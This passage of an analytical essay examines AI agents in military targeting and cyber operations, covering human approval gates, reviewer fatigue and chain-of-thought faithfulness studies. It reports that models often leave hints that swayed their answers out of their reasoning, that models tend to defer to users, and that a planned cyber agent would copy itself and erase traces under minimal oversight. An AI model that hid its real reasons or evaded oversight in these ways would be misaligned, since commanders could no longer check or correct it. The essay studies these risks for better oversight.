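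Modern targeting staffs are small, which made a mistake like this less likely to be caught. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Some of those 2,000 probably added little, but others might have noticed a football pitch. People presumably made the final decision at Minab, as Admiral Cooper says they always do, but that did not make up for the missing verification.

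After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Optimists have this kind of tool in mind, and an agent may suit the job well because it can read thousands of old notes. But the function would have missed the 2019 note unless someone had connected it to the system where the note was stored. In mid-October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, so outsiders may have to wait to learn what the software showed.

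### Whether the software itself needs a legal review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policies. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only advises.

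On a narrow reading, an agent that lists vehicles does not need a legal review, because it injures nobody and the munition that hits them will already have had its own review. If everything that informs a strike needed a review, lawyers would have to examine maps and weather forecasts too. The narrow reading also fits the common view, which Dorsey criticizes, that decision support is just a tool.

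The broader reading relies on the words "means or method", which must add something to "weapon". A method of warfare is a way of conducting hostilities, and a force that lets agents find and rank its targets has arguably changed how it conducts them. Klaudia Klonowska has written on the review of AI decision-support systems under Article 36, and Damian Copeland on AI as a method of warfare. The broader reading seems better for an agent whose target list goes almost directly to a strike, and weak for an agent that looks up regulations. For agents between those two, a sensible test would be whether people normally rework the output before acting on it.

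The brigade's software would be harder to review than a missile with a fixed job, because it could rank trucks one day and summarize medical reports the next. A useful review would have to assess the agent in a defined role, such as nominating vehicles from drone footage for an officer to approve. It could check whether the software reports nearby houses, whether it can return "unknown", and whether the officer can see which vehicles it discarded.

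The same role may also pass from one model to another. According to The Cove, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 commits the armed forces to a review when they acquire a system, while Klonowska and Copeland's work raises the question of whether forces must review it again after someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. Washington's break with Anthropic shows that a model can be replaced for reasons unrelated to its performance. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, a full legal review of each new model looks unrealistic. A force could instead keep a fixed set of legally difficult cases, including a dairy beside a gun position, run every new model through them and call the lawyers back when the answers change. This test would miss any problem the cases didn't cover.

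## Choosing where a person must decide

Humanitarian law leaves the judgment about each target with people, but it does not specify when in an agent's work they must make it. A staff can put an approval gate, where work stops until a named person decides, at almost any step. It can instead rely on limits or supervision. Each arrangement lets a person change only some things and takes time that the person could spend elsewhere.

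### Six arrangements

Having a person approve the agent's final product takes the least effort and is the most familiar arrangement, since commanders already approve target lists this way. It works well when the reviewer can check the product without the agent's help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to agents, calls this property verifiability. A reviewer can check software by running its tests, but checking open-ended research takes expensive expert labour. A planner can compare a proposed bridge crossing with the engineers' load table. A target list is harder to check, because the officer needs evidence that the agent may have left out.

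A staff can instead have an officer approve the agent's plan before the work starts. The officer's decisions then shape everything the agent does, and the officer can make them before time is short. If the brigade's officer decides in advance that only ammunition counts as supplies, that decision applies to all 400 trucks. But the officer doesn't yet know which questions will matter, and the agent may revise the plan as soon as it sees the data.

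Approval gates at chosen decision points let a person step in while the discarded trucks are still available. Errors tend to enter early in a run, so an early gate can stop one before other sub-agents build on it. But the work has to wait while the officer leaves another task and catches up on this one. Choosing the points is also hard. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until someone can verify each part. This suits code, but in the brigade it could make things worse, because every sub-agent might pass its own check while no check covers whether the seventh truck carries shells.

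Another option is to require a person's approval only before irreversible steps. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending one or deleting a database, and want agents to get explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions. For the brigade, such a step would be passing the vehicles' positions to the crew that fires. This keeps approvals few and puts them where a mistake would do the most harm. But a step that is reversible in software may not be reversed in practice. For years, anyone with access could have corrected the database entry for the school at Minab, and nobody did.

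An agent can work without pausing if its area, time and targets are limited and its work is reviewed afterwards. It can work all night within 15 kilometres of the guns, with read-only access to the footage and a cap on the number of vehicles it may nominate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible work, and permissions that expire with the task for anything serious. An agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent should pass on only the access that part requires. Limits hold even when nobody is watching, provided ordinary code enforces them. They do not improve the agent's judgment inside the boundary, and the dairy is inside it. Review afterwards can correct the next list but cannot undo a strike.

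Finally, a person can monitor the work and stop it. This suits long tasks and defences that must react in seconds, and it may catch problems that nobody foresaw. Watching only the results takes less effort than watching the intermediate steps, but Tomašev and colleagues consider watching the steps essential for long or critical tasks. They also ask how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but do not give a number. A supervisor following six sub-agents has to notice a bad step among many good ones, and runs that go wrong often look normal.

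### Seventy-two seconds

The time available for review depends on the pace a force wants. The best-known public figures come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven's targeting functions in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, reports that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched a 2003 cell of 2,000. It also reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss.

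If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would make 50 and have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco does not make this calculation. She attributes the aim of 1,000 decisions an hour to firing units, not to the cell of 20, and it is a hope rather than a measured rate. Each person would have 72 seconds only if all 20 did nothing but decide and only one of them looked at each target. If two people checked every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. A commander who had to decide all 1,000 alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. People could, however, dismiss obvious mistakes almost at once and keep more time for the hard cases.

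No public source seems to show that the corps has reached 1,000 decisions an hour. It was still running the exercises in spring 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Maven has spread far beyond the corps. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official for the number of users in September.

As a rough comparison, the 1,000 or so strikes on the first day of the war with Iran averaged about 42 an hour. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites CSIS for a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, or 13 to 21 an hour. These figures count only strikes, so staffs made more decisions than this if they also rejected many proposals.

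Claims about the software's capacity are larger. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, puts it at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Even 5,000 a day is about 208 an hour, about a fifth of the Army's aim. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain in speed from language models, but its source is an unnamed official in Manson's book, so this is probably the same claim.

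At 72 seconds each, the invented brigade's twelve approvals take about 14 minutes. Reviewing the thirty earlier choices adds 36 minutes, for a total of about 50. That is a reasonable amount of time for a list that may lead to twelve strikes, but it would greatly slow a cell working at the Army's hoped-for pace. If every twelve targets came with thirty choices to review, the same 20 people would get through about 285 targets an hour instead of 1,000.

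Commanders may therefore feel pressure to skip the earlier choices. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) warns that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate the people and time that judgment still needs. Officers may also check less themselves if they believe that the software "already cross-checks everything".

### Why more gates can mean less judgment

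Adding gates does not give the brigade's officer more time. If the officer still has 14 minutes but must answer 42 requests instead of 12, each one gets about 20 seconds, which is roughly the disputed figure for Lavender.

The officer may also stop thinking about the requests. Suppose 28 of the 30 choices are harmless. An officer who approves everything is right 28 times and hears nothing about the other two until after a strike, if ever, and so learns to treat approval as the correct answer. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to constant and often false alarms. They expect overseers who get too many requests to fall back on "heuristic approval", approving out of habit without a proper check. Their paper is a design proposal and does not measure how quickly this happens to targeting staff.

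Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, then came to trust it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one person's experience, but Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the same worry came up at a hearing in Washington in September.

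Tomašev and colleagues propose letting routine work pass without interruption and making approval harder when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for example by requiring a written reason. This depends on a reliable signal of uncertainty, which sub-agents often lose when they pass on work. The brigade could instead use triggers that ordinary code can detect, such as a house near the proposed strike or two conflicting reports.

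A gate also fails if refusing hurts the officer's career. In the Cipher Brief column *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, Joey Gagnard imagines a commander who ignores the software's advice and then loses a battle. Gagnard argues that if the army punishes that commander, future commanders will follow the software blindly. The same pressure could affect a staff officer who keeps removing vehicles the software ranked highly, especially if superiors judge the staff by how many targets it produces.

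This is a reason to ask the officer fewer questions, each worth answering, and to allow enough time to answer them. It is not a reason to rely on a single approval at the end, because an officer can also approve a list of twelve items out of habit.

### Commanding an agent as a member of a unit

Some military researchers think approval gates are based on the wrong relationship between commanders and autonomous systems. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that commanders treat these systems as unit members with limited authority. They build on mission command, a philosophy that dates back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. Under mission command, a leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it.

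Some critics object to meaningful human control because they take it to mean close supervision with the ability to intervene. Such supervision needs a communications link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. These critics want accountability to come from the unit's rules, training and chain of command instead, and they would apply this approach to all military AI, including decision support.

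In a fictional example, a commander asks an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes with estimates of time, exposure and breakdown risk, and the commander chooses the partly covered one. The order puts concealment ahead of speed and requires the vehicle to report if its exposure rises or if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle then repeats the mission and its limits to the commander, which soldiers call a back brief.

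On the way, dust slows the vehicle, and the 2 to 3% loss is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the freedom to act within a commander's intent. The case also shows a limit being set aside just when it applied, with approval coming only after the decision. Carrying on was sensible because delay could have killed the soldier. An agent that loses contact while preparing a strike should stop, since humanitarian law never requires an attack. Commanders should therefore decide in advance what an agent does when it cannot reach them. Kate Devitt's earlier version of meaningful human command, from 2023, is closer to this. It has commanders specify well-bounded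 actions for a range of situations, an idea borrowed from patients' advance directives for medical care.

Critics can object that an agent does not share a commander's intent as a trained subordinate does. A sergeant sent to find supply trucks knows that the aim is to silence the guns, has trained with the officer and will have to live with any mistake. If a truck is carrying milk, the sergeant can see that the order no longer fits. A language model may summarize the same aim very well in a back brief, but that is weak evidence of what the agent will do forty steps later.

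Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this. They rate mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and say that a commander can have confidence only in what a system has been shown to do. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured or even defined a machine's understanding of a shared task. Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment rated machines "Yes and No" on shared understanding. Yet Hepworth and colleagues raise that rating to "Yes (functional confidence)", partly on the strength of their own story, which illustrates the idea but does not show that a real vehicle would behave that way.

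Defenders of applying mission command to agents could reply that commanders also give orders to new recruits and allied units whose understanding they cannot measure, and allow them less freedom. That seems right, and it makes mission command a useful source of habits: stating the purpose, asking for a back brief, setting limits and listing the events that require a report. The comparison does not justify trusting an agent to improvise outside those limits.

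### Grading authority

Commanders give subordinates different amounts of freedom for different jobs, and several proposals would do the same for agents. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for military doctrine to replace general phrases about humans in or on the loop with three levels of authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. An agent's authority would depend on the function, the level of command and the consequences of a mistake. Planning, logistics, battle management and combining intelligence could have more machine support sooner, while lethal or politically sensitive functions would need more human judgment and legal checking. Headquarters with good communications could use more complex agents than units under jamming.

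Scale AI sells agents for some of the functions that it wants to open to them first, so its ordering needs checking. The invented brigade's thirty choices all count as merging and sorting intelligence, so they would fall in the permissive group even though they determine which trucks a force strikes. Grading by function works only if the consequences of a use can override the grade. An intelligence tool should get the same grade as the strike when it feeds a target list, but could have more freedom when it feeds a weekly summary.

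Tomašev and colleagues also propose grading agents by track record, with strict limits and mandatory oversight for unproven agents and little intervention for those with good records. They note that an agent could build a good record by taking only easy tasks. A staff could also overrate an agent by accident, for example by trusting it in farmland because it identified convoys well on desert roads. A replacement model would have to start as unproven.

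### A procedure for the invented brigade

The staff should start with the worst result the work could lead to. Here that is a strike on civilians, so the task gets the strictest grade even though the agent only sorts footage and reports.

Next, the staff sorts the thirty choices by when someone can settle them. Nine depend on what the commander wants or where to look. These include whether food counts as supplies, how close to the guns a truck must stop and how many nights to search. The officer can answer all nine before the work starts. If the agent later needs to change an answer, it stops and asks, much as Tomašev and colleagues suggest an agent should halt and request new authority.

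Seven others concern how the agent presents its findings. The staff can write a template that always includes nearby houses, conflicting reports and the discarded trucks, and have ordinary code reject any list that omits one of them, so nobody needs to decide each time whether to show them.

The remaining fourteen choices concern evidence, such as putting informants last or accepting a single camera image, and their effect depends on what the agent finds. The staff has the software rerun the analysis with each choice changed, several times because the model's output varies, and checks whether the set of twelve vehicles changes. If, say, four choices change it, the officer reviews those four at a gate before the ranking sub-agent cuts the list, while every truck is still available.

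The last required approval comes before the positions go to the crew. The officer decides on each vehicle separately, and each approval expires after a set time so that nobody strikes on old evidence. Until the strike, the agent keeps watching for reasons to cancel, and either the officer or the crew can stop the attack. If the agent cannot reach the officer about a doubtful vehicle, that vehicle comes off the list.

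The table divides the same 50 minutes among these gates. All the figures are invented.

| Gate | What the officer decides | Decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Definitions and search limits | 9 | 10 minutes |
| Before the ranking | Evidence choices that change the list | 4 | 10 minutes |
| Before positions go to the crew | Each vehicle | 12 | 30 minutes |

The officer now makes 25 decisions instead of 42 and has two and a half minutes for each vehicle instead of 72 seconds. The officer would probably see the dairy truck at the gate before the ranking. When the software gives informants the same weight as cameras, the seventh truck drops off the list, so the officer reads the report about the dairy and asks for a daylight image. This works only if the software links the report, which mentions the road, to that truck.

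The staff should record how often each gate changes the result, and test the gates in exercises that use data with known errors. They should move or redesign any gate where people miss those errors, and repeat the sorting when a new model arrives.

On a bad day the officer may have only 14 minutes for the last gate, which is enough to give five vehicles two and a half minutes each. The other seven can wait for the next list.

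## Checking that reviewers understand what the agent tells them

In the invented procedure, the officer has two and a half minutes to judge each vehicle before its position goes to the crew. People who approve a strike are legally expected to verify the target, so the two and a half minutes help only if the officer understands what the recommendation is based on. An officer who doesn't understand it can still approve the vehicle as a target, and the log will look the same as it would for an officer who does.

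### What the officer needs to know

In the invented example, the seventh truck is collecting milk. The officer needs to know which evidence supports its place on the list and where each item came from. If the list cites two similar intercepts, they may be separate reports or one message that two receivers picked up.

The officer also needs to know what else could explain the evidence. A covered truck that stops near the guns before dawn may carry shells, bread or milk churns, and the footage looks much the same whichever it is. The agent's argument about the truck is weak unless the agent looked for evidence that would tell these loads apart.

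The agent's confidence figure has the same limit as the 0.94 in the imagined strike decision. The 70% at which the agent accepted the truck measures how closely images match, and no step estimated the chance that it carries ammunition.

Omissions are the hardest to judge because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing. Here the agent did not mention the gap in the second night's footage or the informant's report about the dairy.

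A supervisor could test an officer's understanding by asking which fact would change the decision. Someone who has understood the case for the truck might answer "a farm that sends out milk before dawn". Finding the point that a conclusion depends on is harder than it sounds. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read step-by-step reasoning from a language model and picked the step that led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the readers scored between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format.

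### Why a model's explanation may not be its reason

If the officer asks why the truck is on the list, the model writes its reply only after being asked, so the reply may not give the real reason. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is better evidence because the model bases its answer partly on it. But the order, retrieved documents and stored notes can also influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. For example, if the brigade's order mentioned in passing that the supplies probably come along the eastern road, the model might move trucks on that road up the list, while its explanation mentions only their loads and their stops at night.

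Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be true. The truck may well have stopped near the guns twice, even if something else put it on the list.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. Researchers can ask the model to answer without reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, or replace it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little to do with it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a finer test, in which researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer depended on a given sentence less than 18% of the time. For versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model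 trained to reason at length, the figure was 36 to 40% when judging the sentiment of a text and 91 to 93% in mathematics. A low figure does not prove that the reasoning was false, since some of the removed sentences may only have repeated others, but it does mean that a reader cannot assume the answer depends on every step.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested DeepSeek-R1 and one of the company's own models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by putting hints into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's in 39%. The researchers also found that when training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

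Young ran a similar test on 12 models from nine developers, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier reply, and another to a leaked answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

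It did so in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

These newer figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases with a different set of checks raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that measures of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks, and that a gain on one may not carry over to others. A company that advertises faithful explanations should therefore have to name the test and task it used.

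The differences between hints are more useful to a military staff. Models acknowledged the leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. An agent on a long task repeatedly rereads its own earlier conclusions in stored notes, and an officer's guess in an order resembles the professor's opinion. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because models tend to go along with the people they serve. An officer could therefore receive a version of the staff's own guess and mistake it for independent confirmation.

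A model may mention a hint in its reasoning text but leave it out of its answer. With a cruder keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. An officer normally reads the answer, so a force that buys an agent should insist on keeping the reasoning text and should have someone read it for the vehicles that matter most.

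Some researchers think this kind of test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, though its experiments used only small models. The objection is reasonable. A professor's remark might prompt a model to reconsider a question, and the model could then give its real reasons for its answer without mentioning the remark. Young also cites researchers who hold that imperfect reasoning text can still help people spot dangerous behaviour. In the brigade's case, a mention of the informant's report in the reasoning would be valuable, but the officer could conclude very little if the reasoning didn't mention it.

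### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the reader tell good recommendations from bad ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

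People agreed with the model more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was right, an explanation raised the share of people who answered correctly from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, the share who avoided its mistake fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. People who read explanations also felt more confident and wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions.

A staff that tests its software by overall accuracy could miss that explanations made people worse at catching errors, which is the reviewer's job. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with explanations would be right about 72% of the time and those without about 63%, so the explanations would look like a success.

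Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. People relied on those three less. This is little help with the dairy truck, because its entry contains no contradictions.

Omissions are much harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable, often with an error planted in it. Readers flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the reasoning that contained no error, so they probably flagged some of the omissions without noticing what was missing. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they trusted the system. AI models given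 the same task also missed omissions far more often than other errors, so a second model is a poor safeguard against a missing report.

Making moral judgments about pictures is very different from reviewing target lists, and each person saw only one example. But an officer with twelve vehicles to approve faces the same difficulty of noticing that something is missing.

### Two experiments with aircraft

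Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, while algorithm aversion is the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy.

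After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, people then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether that source was well tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that greater knowledge corrects this. A short course might therefore move people from caution to overconfidence, which matters for a department that had trained about one in forty users of GenAI.mil by May. But these rates include changes to the right answer,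 so they measure reliance more directly than error.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

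Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain this encouraging result, but they cannot show that it does, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians. Cadets are also not yet officers, and the volunteers took the survey without a commander waiting for a list.

The figures on rejected advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, counting anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting it. The number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so the figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew disregarded the ship's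 combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

The aircraft experiments used short recommendations about pictures, and the experiments on language-model explanations used civilian readers. None of them tested an officer weighing an agent's written case for a strike.

### What a reviewer adds

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A partly attentive reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Of the 970 recommendations the reviewer approves, 70 (7.2%) are wrong, compared with 10% without review.

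The reviewer has helped, but less than the claim "a human approved every target" suggests. If errors were independent, a list of twelve approved vehicles would contain at least one mistake about 59% of the time, compared with 72% for an unreviewed list of the same length.

The table compares this reviewer with others. Two of its rows are based on Park and colleagues' detection rates and the assumption that reviewers reject everything they flag.

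| Reviewer (invented calculation) | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Approved | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Rejects 30 wrong ones | 30 | 0 | 970 | 70 (7.2%) |
| Rejects 30 at random | 3 | 27 | 970 | 97 (10%) |
| Catches omissions at the experimental rate | 39 | 140 | 821 | 61 (7.4%) |
| Catches contradictions at the experimental rate | 69 | 140 | 791 | 31 (3.9%) |

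A reviewer who catches omissions at the experimental rate does about as well as the hypothetical reviewer, but also rejects 140 good recommendations. In a targeting staff, someone would soon complain about those rejections, and the reviewer might start to flag fewer recommendations.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Links to sources have the best direct evidence behind them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources without an explanation raised the share of people who avoided the model's mistake from 21.8% to 31.8%. When the model also gave an explanation, the share was only 23.1%, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. People clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. This suggests that the brigade should show the image and the informant's report on the screen instead of linking to them, and keep the agent's argument short. The staff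 also has to search for evidence against the choice of target, because an agent will not link to a report it has ignored.

Kim and colleagues note that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others do not. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, so an agent's estimate of its own uncertainty may mislead even an attentive officer. The staff can at least remove words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" from the template, since confident wording worsened detection.

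An agent's measured track record may help reviewers more than its description of its own confidence. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Trained people may therefore make good use of an error rate measured on similar targets, although this result shows only that the cadets responded to the label.

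Another remedy is to have a person analyse the evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion. Someone who has already noticed the milk churns will not easily accept "ammunition supply vehicle". Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that the best designs make people check the output independently. Their own experiment is weaker support than it appears. Everyone judged the aircraft before seeing the advice, so without a comparison group that saw the advice first, it cannot show what the first judgment contributed. Because the method takes time, the brigade could use it for only two or three of the twelve vehicles, chosen at random, with an analyst who works from the raw footage and reports.

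The case for planting errors in training is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people miss more of a machine's mistakes when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Exercises with known errors would give officers practice at finding mistakes they might otherwise see once a month. But Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues planted errors to measure detection, not to train people, so their results do not show that practice helps. A staff could find out by testing officers before and after the exercises, with omissions among the errors. It should keep planted targets out of live lists, because one that slipped through could lead to a strike.

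Refusal rates are easy to collect and easy to misread. In the table, the reviewer who rejects 30 wrong recommendations and the one who rejects 30 at random both refuse 3%, although only the first reviewer's refusals are useful. The rate becomes informative when the staff has measured the agent's error rate separately. If tests on similar data show that 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers refuse 3%, at least 70 errors in every 1,000 recommendations are getting through, even if every refusal is correct. A refusal rate above 10% would not prove that reviewers are catching the errors, since they could be rejecting the wrong vehicles. If commanders set a target for refusals, officers could meet it by rejecting vehicles at random.

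### When an explanation is enough

For some tasks, nobody needs to know how the model reached its answer. A planner can check the bridge crossing against the load table, for example. The explanation then works like a mathematical proof, which a reader can check without knowing how the mathematician thought of it.

Lim and colleagues found support for this in tasks that readers could check, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. When the researchers planted an error in plain step-by-step reasoning, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time, compared with 60% for a bare answer. The comparison is rough, because a bare answer has few steps to search. Participants most often preferred a format that sets out a plan and then carries it out, but with it they found only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct texts, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. An army should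 therefore choose the layout of an agent's explanations by testing how many errors officers find, since they may find fewer with the layout they prefer.

Staff can rely on an agent's explanation when someone can check each step against something the agent did not write, and when the list of steps is complete. The translation of an intercept meets both conditions if a linguist has the recording. The agent's case for targeting a truck can meet the first, because an officer can look at the footage, measure the distance to the guns and read the intercept. But the case also depends on the claim that nothing suggests an innocent purpose, and the agent's explanation cannot establish that. Someone has to search the reports again without the agent, starting from the road the truck uses.

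## Setting limits for agents in cyber operations

The brigade's officer can remove a truck from the target list because the agent only writes the list and a crew does the firing. An agent in a cyber operation may break into the enemy's computers and disable them itself, so there may be no later step where someone could catch a mistake.

### Why the engagement is hard to find

Suppose, extending the invented example, that the brigade asks a cyber unit to disable the software that schedules the artillery unit's ammunition deliveries. The unit has access to one laptop on the enemy's network but does not know where the software runs. The agent has to explore the network, work out what each machine does, decide which to enter next and finally disable something. Most of these steps look trivial by themselves, and only the last looks like an engagement. By then the agent has already chosen the target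 and entered a dozen other machines.

The effects can also spread. The scheduling software may share a server with a haulage company that delivers food, and disabling the server would stop both.

Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme to develop agents that would enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. Operators could set initial triggers for what and where to attack, but according to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". There is no public sign of a working tool, and the command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage.

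A trigger that identifies the right target does not limit the route an agent takes to reach it. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asks whether an agent might go through an American water utility because the enemy had staged its operation there, and take down the utility too.

People also cannot follow an agent's steps as they happen. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, as Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Even if checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a person would need about 18 days to check those two days of output.

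### Who approves an American cyber operation

Because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, approval to use agents in cyber operations depends on authorities that predate them. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* directs the secretary of defense to conduct such operations "when appropriately authorized". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) says that the law treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, so the separate procedure for covert action does not apply to them.

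The president can give that authorization or delegate it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, from August 2018, delegated authority to the secretary so that Cyber Command could carry out offensive operations more quickly, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The legal site Lawfare describes the memorandum as the executive branch's internal rules on when commanders may use cyber capabilities without going to the president. In 2022 the Biden administration considered pulling back part of the delegation. Representative Gallagher argued that the delegation gave the military necessary speed, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. The government has not published the memorandum's text, so outsiders cannot tell which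 effects still need the president's approval.

Below the secretary, orders go through the operational chain of command. The Pentagon's senior cyber policy official told a House committee in April that her office supervises cyber policy but does not control operational matters (Sutton 2026). She expects AI to automate "lower risk areas" of cyber work but did not define them. Lawyers review proposed operations, a process the department's general counsel discussed in a speech, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (Ney 2020).

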